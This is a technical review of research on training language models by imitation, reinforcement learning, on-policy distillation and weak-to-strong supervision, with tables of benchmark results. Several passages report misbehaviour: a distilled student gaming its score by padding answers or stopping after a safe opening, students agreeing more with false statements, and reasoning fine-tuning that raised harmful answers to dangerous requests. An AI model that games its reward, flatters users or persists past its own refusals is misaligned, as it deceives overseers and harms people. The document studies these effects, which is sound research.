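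There is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Matching recall means comparing a hinted student after 60 steps with an unhinted one after 170, and the extra practice may itself improve general skill. The same experiment allows a comparison at roughly equal training time:

| Training | Step | Same problem | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
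| GRPO with key-idea hints | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 120 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| GRPO with key-idea hints | 110 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The difference disappears on unrelated problems. After 60 steps, the hinted student is ahead on the three nearest levels and about even on the other two, so at that point the hints seem to help without doing harm. But by step 110 or 120, the unhinted student has improved on the same algorithm family and the hinted one has not. The resulting 12-point gap is the experiment's best evidence that hints narrow what a student learns.

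This evidence is still weak. Each level has 64 problems, so a 12-point difference is only about eight problems. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary whether the hints faded or how much the student practised without them. POPE's mix of hinted and unhinted practice might prepare students better for unfamiliar problems, but its tests did not measure distance in this way.

### Whose solutions the student imitates

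Three of the students in the first table trained by ordinary imitation and differed only in whose solutions they imitated. The student that copied correct programs it had written before training scored 0.29 and 0.31 on the two farthest levels. The one that copied the reference solutions scored 0.19 and 0.22, and the one that copied solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.17 and 0.14.

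The student trained on its own solutions scored above the untrained model at every level and came within four points of reinforcement learning on the far levels. Most of the harm on those levels therefore seems to come from copying someone else's solutions. The ranking of the three sets of solutions also matches how surprising each was to the student. Perplexity, a measure of surprise that is 1 for text the model predicts with certainty, was 1.30 for the student's own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for GPT-OSS's.

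On problems close to its training, the student trained on its own verified attempts did worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the new language it scored 0.40, against 0.54 for GRPO, even though only 6.8 percent of its C++ programs failed to compile. Evidence from other tasks is scarce. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) also trained a student on its own verified attempts, but its training set was small and some of the test runs were incomplete, so it left open whether this training produces transfer.

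The self-distilled student also practised on its own attempts, but its teacher was a copy of itself that could see the reference solution. At 60 percent recall, it did better on new languages and stories than the student that imitated reference solutions, but much worse on the two far levels than the untrained model. Its score on both far levels had already fallen to 0.12 after 20 steps.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with putting a solved seed problem in the untrained model's prompt. That raised the model's score to 0.63 when the new problem was the seed problem with a different story, but lowered it to 0.17 for problems from the same algorithm family and 0.10 for unrelated problems. A solved example misleads the model unless it matches the new problem. Self-distillation seems to have permanently trained the student to behave this way.

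Self-distillation can also have the opposite effect, depending on how the student answers during training. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) varied only this, keeping the teacher and the reference solutions the same. Students that answered directly during training did better than the untrained model, while students that reasoned at length did worse. The longer answers also changed the share of each attempt that the teacher scored, so answer style may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues' student reasons at length, which fits the losses they found.

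### More problems and a second model

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning with 256 seeds instead of 64, the two methods did about equally well on the two farthest levels. Reinforcement learning kept its advantage with the new language and had a smaller advantage with new stories.

They also repeated it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and again describe the far levels as converging. But at 50 percent recall, reinforcement learning still scored higher on those levels, with 0.18 and 0.09 against 0.11 and 0.07 for imitation and 0.12 and 0.03 for the untrained model. They don't report results for hints, self-distillation or imitation of the student's own solutions for either repetition, so the findings on those methods come from one small model and 64 seeds.

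The set-up also put imitation at an unusual disadvantage. The student that copied reference solutions had one solution per seed and trained on batches of 64, so by step 900 it had trained on the same 64 solutions about 900 times. The student trained by GRPO had trained on more than ten thousand fresh attempts by step 170. Several other studies examine how much of reinforcement learning's advantage would remain if imitation had better data.

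### When imitation keeps up

In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up the claim that imitation transfers poorly in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, and RL is reinforcement learning). According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they used an arithmetic card game and a navigation task to train a model that reads images and text. When trained by imitation, the model did well on the training version of each task but poorly when the rules or the visual setting changed. When trained by reinforcement learning, it coped with these changes, though it still needed some imitation first to learn to answer in the right format.

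In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and then found a simple way to prevent it. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen student trained to imitate correct moves solved 98 percent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the four moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. It still answered "up" and "down". When Lin and colleagues gave it the new instructions but accepted the old words without telling it, it solved 93 percent. The student could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, which had never changed during training.

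They then used random words for the moves in every training example. With this change alone, the student solved 84 to 92 percent of puzzles with new names for the moves. To solve harder puzzles, it also needed examples that included the reasoning behind each move. With both changes, the student solved 40 percent of puzzles on a larger grid with two boxes, compared with 10 percent for a student trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning students are a weak comparison, however, because one of them, a Llama model, solved only 43 percent of the ordinary puzzles it had trained on.

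Researchers may also underestimate imitation because they stop training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model, then tested them on other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, a student with 8 billion parameters scored 37.5 percent before training, 27.3 percent after one pass through the data and 48.5 percent after eight. The score of a student with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 14.3 to 9.4 percent over eight passes. Ren and colleagues think that weak students pick up only the length of the reasoning, while stronger ones learn habits such as checking their work and going back when an approach fails.

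The quality of the solutions also mattered. Training a 14-billion-parameter student on short human-written solutions lowered its score on programming problems from 37.5 to 20.4 percent, whereas training it on the larger model's reasoning about the same problems raised the score to 55.1 percent. Training it with GRPO on those problems raised the score to 44.0 percent. The comparison between GRPO and imitation did not control for computing time, and the imitating student had a more capable teacher, while the GRPO student learned only from a reward.

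Training can also transfer unwanted behavior. After training on the long reasoning, the same 14-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to 53.7 percent of a set of dangerous requests, up from 20.0 percent. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that the student had learned to persist past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

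### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, addressed the imbalance in data directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. The untrained model averaged 33.8 and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8. For imitation, they varied both the source of the solutions and their number:

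| Source of the solutions | One per problem | As many as reinforcement learning used |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The student after reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90 percent from that student, 10 percent from the stronger model | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The larger sets contained about 138,000 solutions, most of them wrong, because reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. Imitation did as well as reinforcement learning with that much data from a source close to the student. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful, given standard errors of about 0.4 on each score. Solutions from the stronger model still helped much less, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

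Some of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. On a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions, the student that imitated one solution per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1 percent, while guessing would score about 10 percent. Many of its answers were probably in a form the grader could not read. Without that benchmark and a closely related one, reinforcement learning's lead over this student shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

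Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to variety, since larger sets include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They got worse results when they repeated a smaller set to use the same amount of compute. For long reasoning, however, Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. The right balance of variety and repetition may depend on how hard the solutions are to learn.

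These successes with imitation still relied on reinforcement learning to find much of what the students imitated. Hou and colleagues' best solutions came mostly from a version of the student already trained by reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

More demonstrations don't always help, either. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Imitation stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, although the researchers tried up to 64,000. Reinforcement learning did about as well as imitation in the training setting and 42.6 percent better with unfamiliar objects and tables. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training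 with similar results. Average success rates were 0.75 for reinforcement learning and 0.55 for imitation on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.94 and 0.78 on familiar ones. By these figures, reinforcement learning already had much of its advantage on familiar tasks. When the task changed, it kept about 80 percent of its success rate, and imitation kept about 71 percent.

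## Experiments in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts

In the tests on unfamiliar problems, students that copied another model's solutions usually transferred less than students that learned from their own attempts. On-policy distillation uses a teacher but avoids this copying, because the student writes every attempt and the teacher only scores it.

### How the teacher scores an attempt

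Once the student has written an attempt $y$ at a prompt $x$, the trainer scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, $\pi_T$, and the student, $\pi_\theta$, give it:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training then makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable.

The score, averaged over the tokens the student might write at a position, equals minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. Raising the average score therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, and the average reaches its maximum of zero when the two agree. Yang and colleagues note in their work on reward extrapolation that most implementations ignore a token's effect on later tokens when scoring it.

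This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is correct. Suppose the student has to multiply 18 by 5. It could correctly halve 18 and multiply by 10, but the teacher nearly always splits 18 into 10 and 8. The table uses made-up probabilities and treats each phrase as a single token.

| Attempt | Phrase | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Half of 18" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
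| | "is 9," | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| | "and 9 × 10" | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 |
| | "is 90" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | "10 × 5 is 50," | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| | "8 × 5 is" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| | "45," | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| | "so 95" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The correct attempt scores −1.96 in total and the wrong one +0.46. Once the student has written "Half of 18 is 9", the teacher gives the rest fairly high probability, but the penalty on the opening teaches the student to avoid a good method. The wrong attempt scores higher because it starts the way the teacher would. Its one mistake, "45", still gets a negative score, so the student also learns something useful from it.

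The teacher's scores often conflict with whether an attempt is correct. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the token scores over each attempt and checked whether the sign matched the result. When the student was a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and the teacher was the same model after GRPO, an average of 49 percent of attempts were either correct with a negative score or wrong with a positive one. The figure was 68 percent for a pair of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. More than 90 percent of all attempts had negative scores, so most of these conflicts must have been correct answers with negative scores.

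A negative score is weaker evidence of harm than this suggests, because it means that the teacher is less likely than the student to write that exact text, and a better teacher may reach the same answer in other words. Discarding the conflicting attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.3 to 49.4. But a student trained only on the conflicting attempts still reached 43.4, compared with 26.3 before training, so those attempts also contained many useful corrections. The filter also needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones, which ordinary on-policy distillation does not need.

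### How far students get

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured both the student's latent ability and its distance from the teacher. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were models from the same family with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. The students either answered directly or reasoned at length first. Those that reasoned at length were first trained briefly by imitation to learn the format. The table shows average percentage scores on three mathematics benchmarks. "Many attempts" means 32 or 48 per problem, depending on the benchmark.

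| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Share of teacher's one-attempt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 92 |
| 1.7 billion, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 74 |
| 0.6 billion, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 55 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 76 |
| 1.7 billion, reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 46 |
| 0.6 billion, reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 34 |

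After distillation, no student solved as many problems in one attempt as it had solved in many attempts before distillation. This held in all 27 comparisons, including those with students that had first been trained to imitate the teacher's own solutions. Smaller students remained further below the teacher.

The first finding is a fairly weak test of a ceiling, because to break it, a student's average accuracy after training would have to exceed the share of problems it had previously solved at least once in up to 48 tries. Stronger evidence is that problems the student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. The largest reasoning student was an exception on AIME 2026, the hardest of the three benchmarks. The number of problems it solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 12 of 30 (40 percent) to 21 (70 percent).

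Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested for the same ceiling with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their student, an untuned Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, learned from several different teachers. The distilled versions were clearly ahead with 64 or fewer attempts, but the untuned model caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that distillation could widen the range of problems a student can solve. The results probably differ because solutions written by a teacher can contain steps the student would never have tried, and those steps rarely come up when the teacher only scores the student's writing.

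Even stopping can be hard to teach by correcting a student's own attempts. A model that reasons at length has to write a marker to close its reasoning before it answers. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest reasoning student closed its reasoning in 58 percent of attempts during the first five training steps and in 11 percent during the next five. Where a student did stop, the teacher usually gave the marker a high probability. But in a typical attempt that ran to the length limit, the probability it gave the marker never rose above about one in ten million. So the teacher could encourage or discourage stops a student already made, but it hardly ever prompted a new one.

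Training mainly preserved the cases in which a student closed its reasoning and answered correctly. Before distillation, the largest student was correct in 52 percent of the attempts where it closed its reasoning, compared with 4 percent for the smallest. Late in training, the largest student still closed its reasoning in 23 percent of attempts, and the smallest in only 2 percent. This explains part of the smallest student's low score. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on problems that it answered both before and after distillation, but its overall score rose by only 5.6 points because it answered less often.

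### When a better teacher teaches worse

Wang and colleagues also compared four teachers for the same student: Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the same two models after further training with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO was the most capable of the four but the worst teacher. Its student stayed at about 2 percent on AIME 2025 throughout training. The student achieved the best final results when taught by the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

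To explain this, they measured whether each teacher's scores separate the student's correct attempts from its wrong ones. Let $\overline{\Delta}$ be the average token score of an attempt. The informativeness of a teacher is then

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\Delta} \mid \text{correct}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\Delta} \mid \text{wrong}\,\big]$$

In the multiplication example, the teacher's scores average −0.49 per phrase for the correct attempt and +0.11 for the wrong one, so $\mathcal{I}$ is about −0.6. A positive value would mean that the teacher tends to score correct attempts higher than wrong ones, even if both scores are negative.

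The strongest teacher's informativeness stayed negative throughout training. For the two teachers without GRPO it was near zero, and their students improved quickly before levelling off. The best teacher's informativeness also started below zero but later became positive, and its student then improved sharply. A single measurement at the start would therefore not have identified the best teacher. With only four teachers and one student tested, the measure is more useful for diagnosing a training run than for choosing a teacher in advance. $\mathcal{I}$ is also lower when the student is already confident in its correct attempts, because the teacher then has little room to give them a higher probability.

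A large, heavily trained teacher does not always fail, either. Gan and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with GRPO into an untuned 4-billion-parameter student, a similar size ratio, and the student's average nearly doubled from 21.8 to 40.7. So the size gap alone cannot explain the failure that Wang and colleagues saw.

A student can also raise its score without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues averaged the token scores over each attempt, so padding could raise the score of a bad attempt. If the first 100 tokens have a total score of −20, the average is −0.2. Adding 900 filler tokens that each score zero brings it to −0.02. In one run, the student's answers grew longer and its average score rose while its accuracy fell. In another, the student learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop, which avoided the harder steps where the teacher might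 disagree. Capping the size of each token's score prevented both problems.

The teacher's scores may be least useful on the problems where the student needs help. If an attempt has gone wrong, the teacher judges what would naturally follow the mistake, which may be just as wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 904 difficult problems with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student moved closer to the teacher during training but did not become more accurate. In three runs of the standard set-up, its score on AIME 2024 changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

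They report that all eight of the configurations they counted lowered accuracy, which would happen by chance less than one percent of the time if each were equally likely to help or harm. But one of the eight learned from a reward without a teacher and another imitated reference solutions, so this is not purely a test of on-policy distillation. The 904 problems also included some that the student solved up to 75 percent of the time. With 30 test problems, the untrained student's score varied between 40.0 and 46.7 percent when they retested it. The same training program raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 percent, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. The student's ability and the difficulty of the problems both changed, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

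### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

Reward extrapolation tries to pass the teacher by continuing in the direction in which the teacher differs from a reference model, usually the student before training. The best student then satisfies

$$\log \pi = \lambda \log \pi_T + (1-\lambda) \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \text{constant}$$

where $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the usual objective. At $\lambda = 0$ the student does not change, and at $\lambda = 1$ it copies the teacher. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and the student gives the better one a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.4. The target becomes 0.46 at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 0.52 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

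Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter student whose teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the student averaged 15.4 percent before training and the teacher 46.0. Ordinary on-policy distillation brought the student to 46.5, and extrapolation with $\lambda = 1.25$ brought it to 48.0. On three programming benchmarks, the student trained with extrapolation scored 62.1 and the teacher 61.2. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training became unstable and results got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens for which the ratio of the two models' probabilities is extreme, whether or not those tokens are useful. Its answers also grew longer as $\lambda$ rose.

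The two-point lead in mathematics is small, and more than half of it comes from one set of 30 problems. Yang and colleagues checked whether more training could have improved the teacher by as much, but another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score to only 46.9. Gan and colleagues provide some independent support, since extrapolation also beat ordinary distillation in all three of their mathematics comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

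With a larger teacher, extrapolation improved the student, but the student still scored far below the teacher. When the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 59.7, the same student reached 42.6 with ordinary distillation and 45.3 with extrapolation. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 23.1 and 25.4, respectively. These results show that when reinforcement learning has improved a model, a copy of the model from before that training can sometimes go slightly further in the same direction, but they don't show a student overtaking a much more capable model.

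### Learning from the difference between two weaker models

A trainer can also take the direction from models smaller than the student. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, compare two small models, one better at the task than the other, and apply the difference between them to the student's starting point. Their target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{start}} \left(\frac{\pi_{+}}{\pi_{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

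where $\pi_+$ is the better small model, $\pi_-$ the worse one, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. The student then learns from this target by on-policy distillation, as if it were an ordinary teacher.

Suppose reinforcement learning has raised a small model's probability of checking its work at some point from 0.1 to 0.3. This changes its odds from 1:9 to 3:7, multiplying them by about 3.9. A larger student that starts at 0.2 has odds of 1:4, and with $\alpha = 1$ the same multiplication gives a target of 0.49. This is higher than the 0.3 the student would reach by copying the trained small model directly, because the target adds the small model's improvement to what the student could already do.

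*Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) derives the same target from the objective with a reward and a KL penalty, where the reward is the difference between the two small models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* also works this way, but its pair is always one small model before and after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of pair with an 8-billion-parameter student. The scores below are averages on the four sets of competition problems that Yang and colleagues used for reward extrapolation.

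| Pair of small models | Better model alone | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 14.9 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| One 4-billion-parameter model, with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 (without hints) | 17.0 | 18.4 |

The first pair gave by far the best result, but its better model, though smaller than the student, scored nearly three times as high. Ordinary distillation from it alone brought the student to 46.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a trainer can save money by running reinforcement learning on a small model and transferring the result to a larger one, although Yu and colleagues did not compare this with reinforcement learning on the larger model itself.

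The second pair is a better example of learning from weaker models, since both did worse than the student on its own. The student gained 6.0 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. With the third pair, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points, but part of the help came from outside the weak model because the hints came from known solutions. All three methods require a trainer to know which side of the comparison is better. If nobody can test a skill, a trainer might not know whether the difference between two models is an improvement.

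The student did not lose general ability in the tests Yu and colleagues ran. After mathematics training with the first pair, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 56.5, while ordinary distillation raised it to 54.4. Its instruction-following score rose slightly, from 26.3 to 27.0, while ordinary distillation lowered it to 25.9. Very large values of $\alpha$ reduced accuracy on most benchmarks, much as large values of $\lambda$ did in reward extrapolation.

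### Following the teacher only when it helps

*When to Follow the Teacher* tested how often a teacher's advice helps. It took 512 attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, replaced one token in each with a 4-billion-parameter teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish. Where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6 percent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8 percent.

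Whether these figures show the teacher to be useless depends on how often the student was right to begin with. The untrained student solves about 57 percent of problems of this kind. If it did equally well on these 512 attempts, the teacher's token turned about 22 percent of the wrong answers right and about 17 percent of the right answers wrong. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because the student rewrote everything after the replaced token.

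The remedy is to weight each of the teacher's suggestions by its advantage for the student:

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $V(h)$ is the student's chance of success if it continues alone, and $Q(h,a)$ is its chance if it writes the teacher's token $a$ and then continues alone. If the student has a 40 percent chance of success, a teacher's token that lowers it to 30 percent gets a weight of −0.1, and one that raises it to 60 percent gets +0.2.

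Trying every suggestion would be very slow, so the method estimates these weights from the student's finished attempts. After a successful attempt, training strengthens the student's tokens, especially those the teacher also considers likely, and weakens the teacher's alternatives. After a failed attempt, it does the opposite.

The method raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 14.7 to 35.0, compared with 32.6 for the better of two versions of on-policy distillation and 22.3 for GRPO. On another competition, HMMT, it scored 15.8, about the same as ordinary distillation at 16.0. In theory, a student trained this way can outperform its teacher. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, a small enough ideal update cannot lower its expected reward, and will raise it if any of the teacher's likely actions has a nonzero advantage. Real training only approximates these updates,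 and the comparison of methods omits the teachers' scores, so it is unclear whether the students outperformed their teachers. Like the filter that Gan and colleagues use, the method requires a reliable reward.

### Letting the teacher take over partway

If the student has gone badly off course, scoring its next thousand tokens may waste time. The teacher could instead write part of the attempt and then hand it back to the student, much as in early rounds of DAgger. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied how much the teacher writes. Their student had 0.6 billion parameters, and they limited its attempts to 515 tokens for this test.

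When the teacher wrote nothing, the student's accuracy peaked at 67.0 percent. The peak was higher when the teacher wrote 7.8 percent of the tokens and highest, at 68.5 percent, when it wrote 15.6 percent. When the teacher wrote 31.5 percent, the peak was only 64.5 percent. All the students got worse after their peak, but those with more help kept more of their accuracy. The student with the most help kept 2.25 times as large a share of its peak accuracy as the student with none. The best amount of help therefore depends partly on when training stops. The peaks are only a few points apart and come from very short attempts, so 15.6 percent is not a general recommendation, and neither are the hint lengths in earlier experiments.

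Wang and colleagues then built MAESTRO, a method in which the amount of help depends on how much the two models disagree. At the end of each paragraph, MAESTRO compares the teacher's most likely tokens with the student's. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over, writing more paragraphs when the disagreement is larger. The teacher can step in at most twice, and the attempt ends after the teacher's last turn.

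| Training | 0.6-billion-parameter student | 1.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 27.2 | 41.2 |
| Takeovers of a fixed number of paragraphs (Relay-OPD) | 29.7 | 45.2 |
| MAESTRO | 31.4 | 47.1 |

These are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. Most of the improvement over ordinary distillation came from letting the teacher take over at all, and a smaller part came from adjusting how much it took over. MAESTRO also shortened the average training attempt by 67 percent compared with ordinary distillation.

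In MAESTRO, the teacher's share of the writing fell from about 16 percent to about 5 percent during training without a schedule for reducing it, because the student became more like the teacher and the two disagreed less often. MAESTRO measures disagreement without checking who is right, which could cause problems for a student that had found a good method of its own. It would have the teacher replace a correct but unusual approach just as it would an error.

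### When the teacher sees what the student cannot

Trainers sometimes give the teacher extra information so that it gives better advice. With images, they may show the teacher an enlarged view of the detail that matters while the student sees only the whole picture. In *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the important detail typically took up about 1 percent of the student's view and 68 percent of the teacher's. The enlargement alone raised an untrained model's accuracy from 50.6 to 77.2 percent.

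One study examined four 4-billion-parameter students that other researchers had trained by having a teacher correct the students' own attempts, each with a different method. Before this training, the model used a tool to zoom in on the image for every question. The four students used the tool on 7 to 59 percent of questions. They also agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did.

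Better imitation could not have solved the problem. Suppose two photographs look identical to the student, but the enlargements show a red truck in one and a blue truck in the other. The teacher gives the correct colour a probability of 0.95 each time. The student can't tell the photographs apart, so the best it can do is give each colour 0.5, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.49 from the teacher however long it trains. Dai and colleagues write the general rule as

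$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, \bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{T} \,\|\, p)$$

where $T$ is the teacher's answer distribution, $p$ is the student's, and $\bar{T}$ is the teacher's average over all the cases that look the same to the student. Training can reduce only the last term.

The student can still copy any behaviour that the teacher shows in every case. Because the teacher already has the enlargement, it always answers at once and never shows how to look for anything. This explains the loss of zooming better than it explains the false agreement, since a student that matched the average exactly would be unsure about the truck's colour.

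The damage did not show up in ordinary test scores. Without zooming, all four students averaged between 76.8 and 80.5 on six image benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for the original model. The damage appeared when Dai and colleagues let the models decide whether to zoom. On two of the benchmarks, access to the tool raised the original model's accuracy by 9.5 points but lowered the students' by 2 to 7 points.

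The paper's own method, LEAP, teaches the student to get the missing information by rewarding it for zooming in on the region that the teacher's enlargement came from. It also encourages the student to zoom on questions that it often gets wrong without zooming. The student still learns what to answer from the teacher. It zoomed on 87 percent of questions and averaged 82.2 on the six benchmarks. When the student was rewarded only for correct final answers, its zoomed view contained the important detail 43 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent under LEAP, because it could often answer correctly from the full picture after zooming in on the wrong place. LEAP did not undo all the harm, as its student still agreed with false statements 10 points more often than the original model.

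## Experiments in which a weaker model labels a stronger model's training data

A weaker teacher may be unable to correct a stronger student's attempts, but it can still label examples for the student to learn from. Existing theory explains how a student can do better than the labels it trains on, but mostly for models much simpler than a language model. Experiments with pretrained language models test whether this happens in practice and what trainers can do to encourage it.

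### OpenAI's first experiments

In 2023 Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran an experiment in which a small language model took the place of human supervisors. It had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

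The performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from the three models' scores. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Gap recovered with ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Answer two-way questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects | Over 20 percent even with very weak teachers, and often over 50 percent for the largest students |
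| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 10 percent, and almost never over 20 percent |

Students did better than their teachers in nearly every combination. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a far weaker model at the level of GPT-2. Larger students recovered more of the gap on these tasks but less of it in chess.

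The poor result in reward modelling is the most worrying for supervision, because developers use reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent people's preferences between answers as clearly as they represent, say, whether a review is positive. To make the task more familiar, they first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without any ratings. This improved PGR by about 10 to 20 percent, even when the model trained on correct labels was also first trained on these conversations.

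### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

Ordinary training pulls the student towards every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a loss term, the confidence loss, that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels.

In a simple version, the student's target could be 75% the teacher's label and 25% the student's own answer. Suppose the student answers "yes". If the teacher leans only slightly towards "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.4, the target is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55, and the student keeps its answer. If the teacher is confident in "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.1, the target is 0.325, and training pushes the student towards "no".

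The confidence loss helped most when the gap between teacher and student was widest. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. This makes sense because the loss strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it can only help if those predictions are usually right when they differ from the teacher's labels.

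Bootstrapping is meant to avoid a wide gap between teacher and student. A small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, up to the largest. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles with two models in between. With direct teaching, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In early tests on the language tasks, bootstrapping brought only small improvements, and in reward modelling it brought none. Burns and colleagues suspect it helped less on these tasks because a wider gap lowered PGR only in chess.

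### How much the students copied

The theory predicts that a student with enough capacity, labels and training time will end up as a copy of its teacher. Burns and colleagues found signs of this even though their students trained only briefly. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once.

On the language tasks, a trainer who used correct labels to stop at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels. The confidence loss reduced the benefit of stopping at the peak, which fell from about 15 points to about 5 for the widest gaps.

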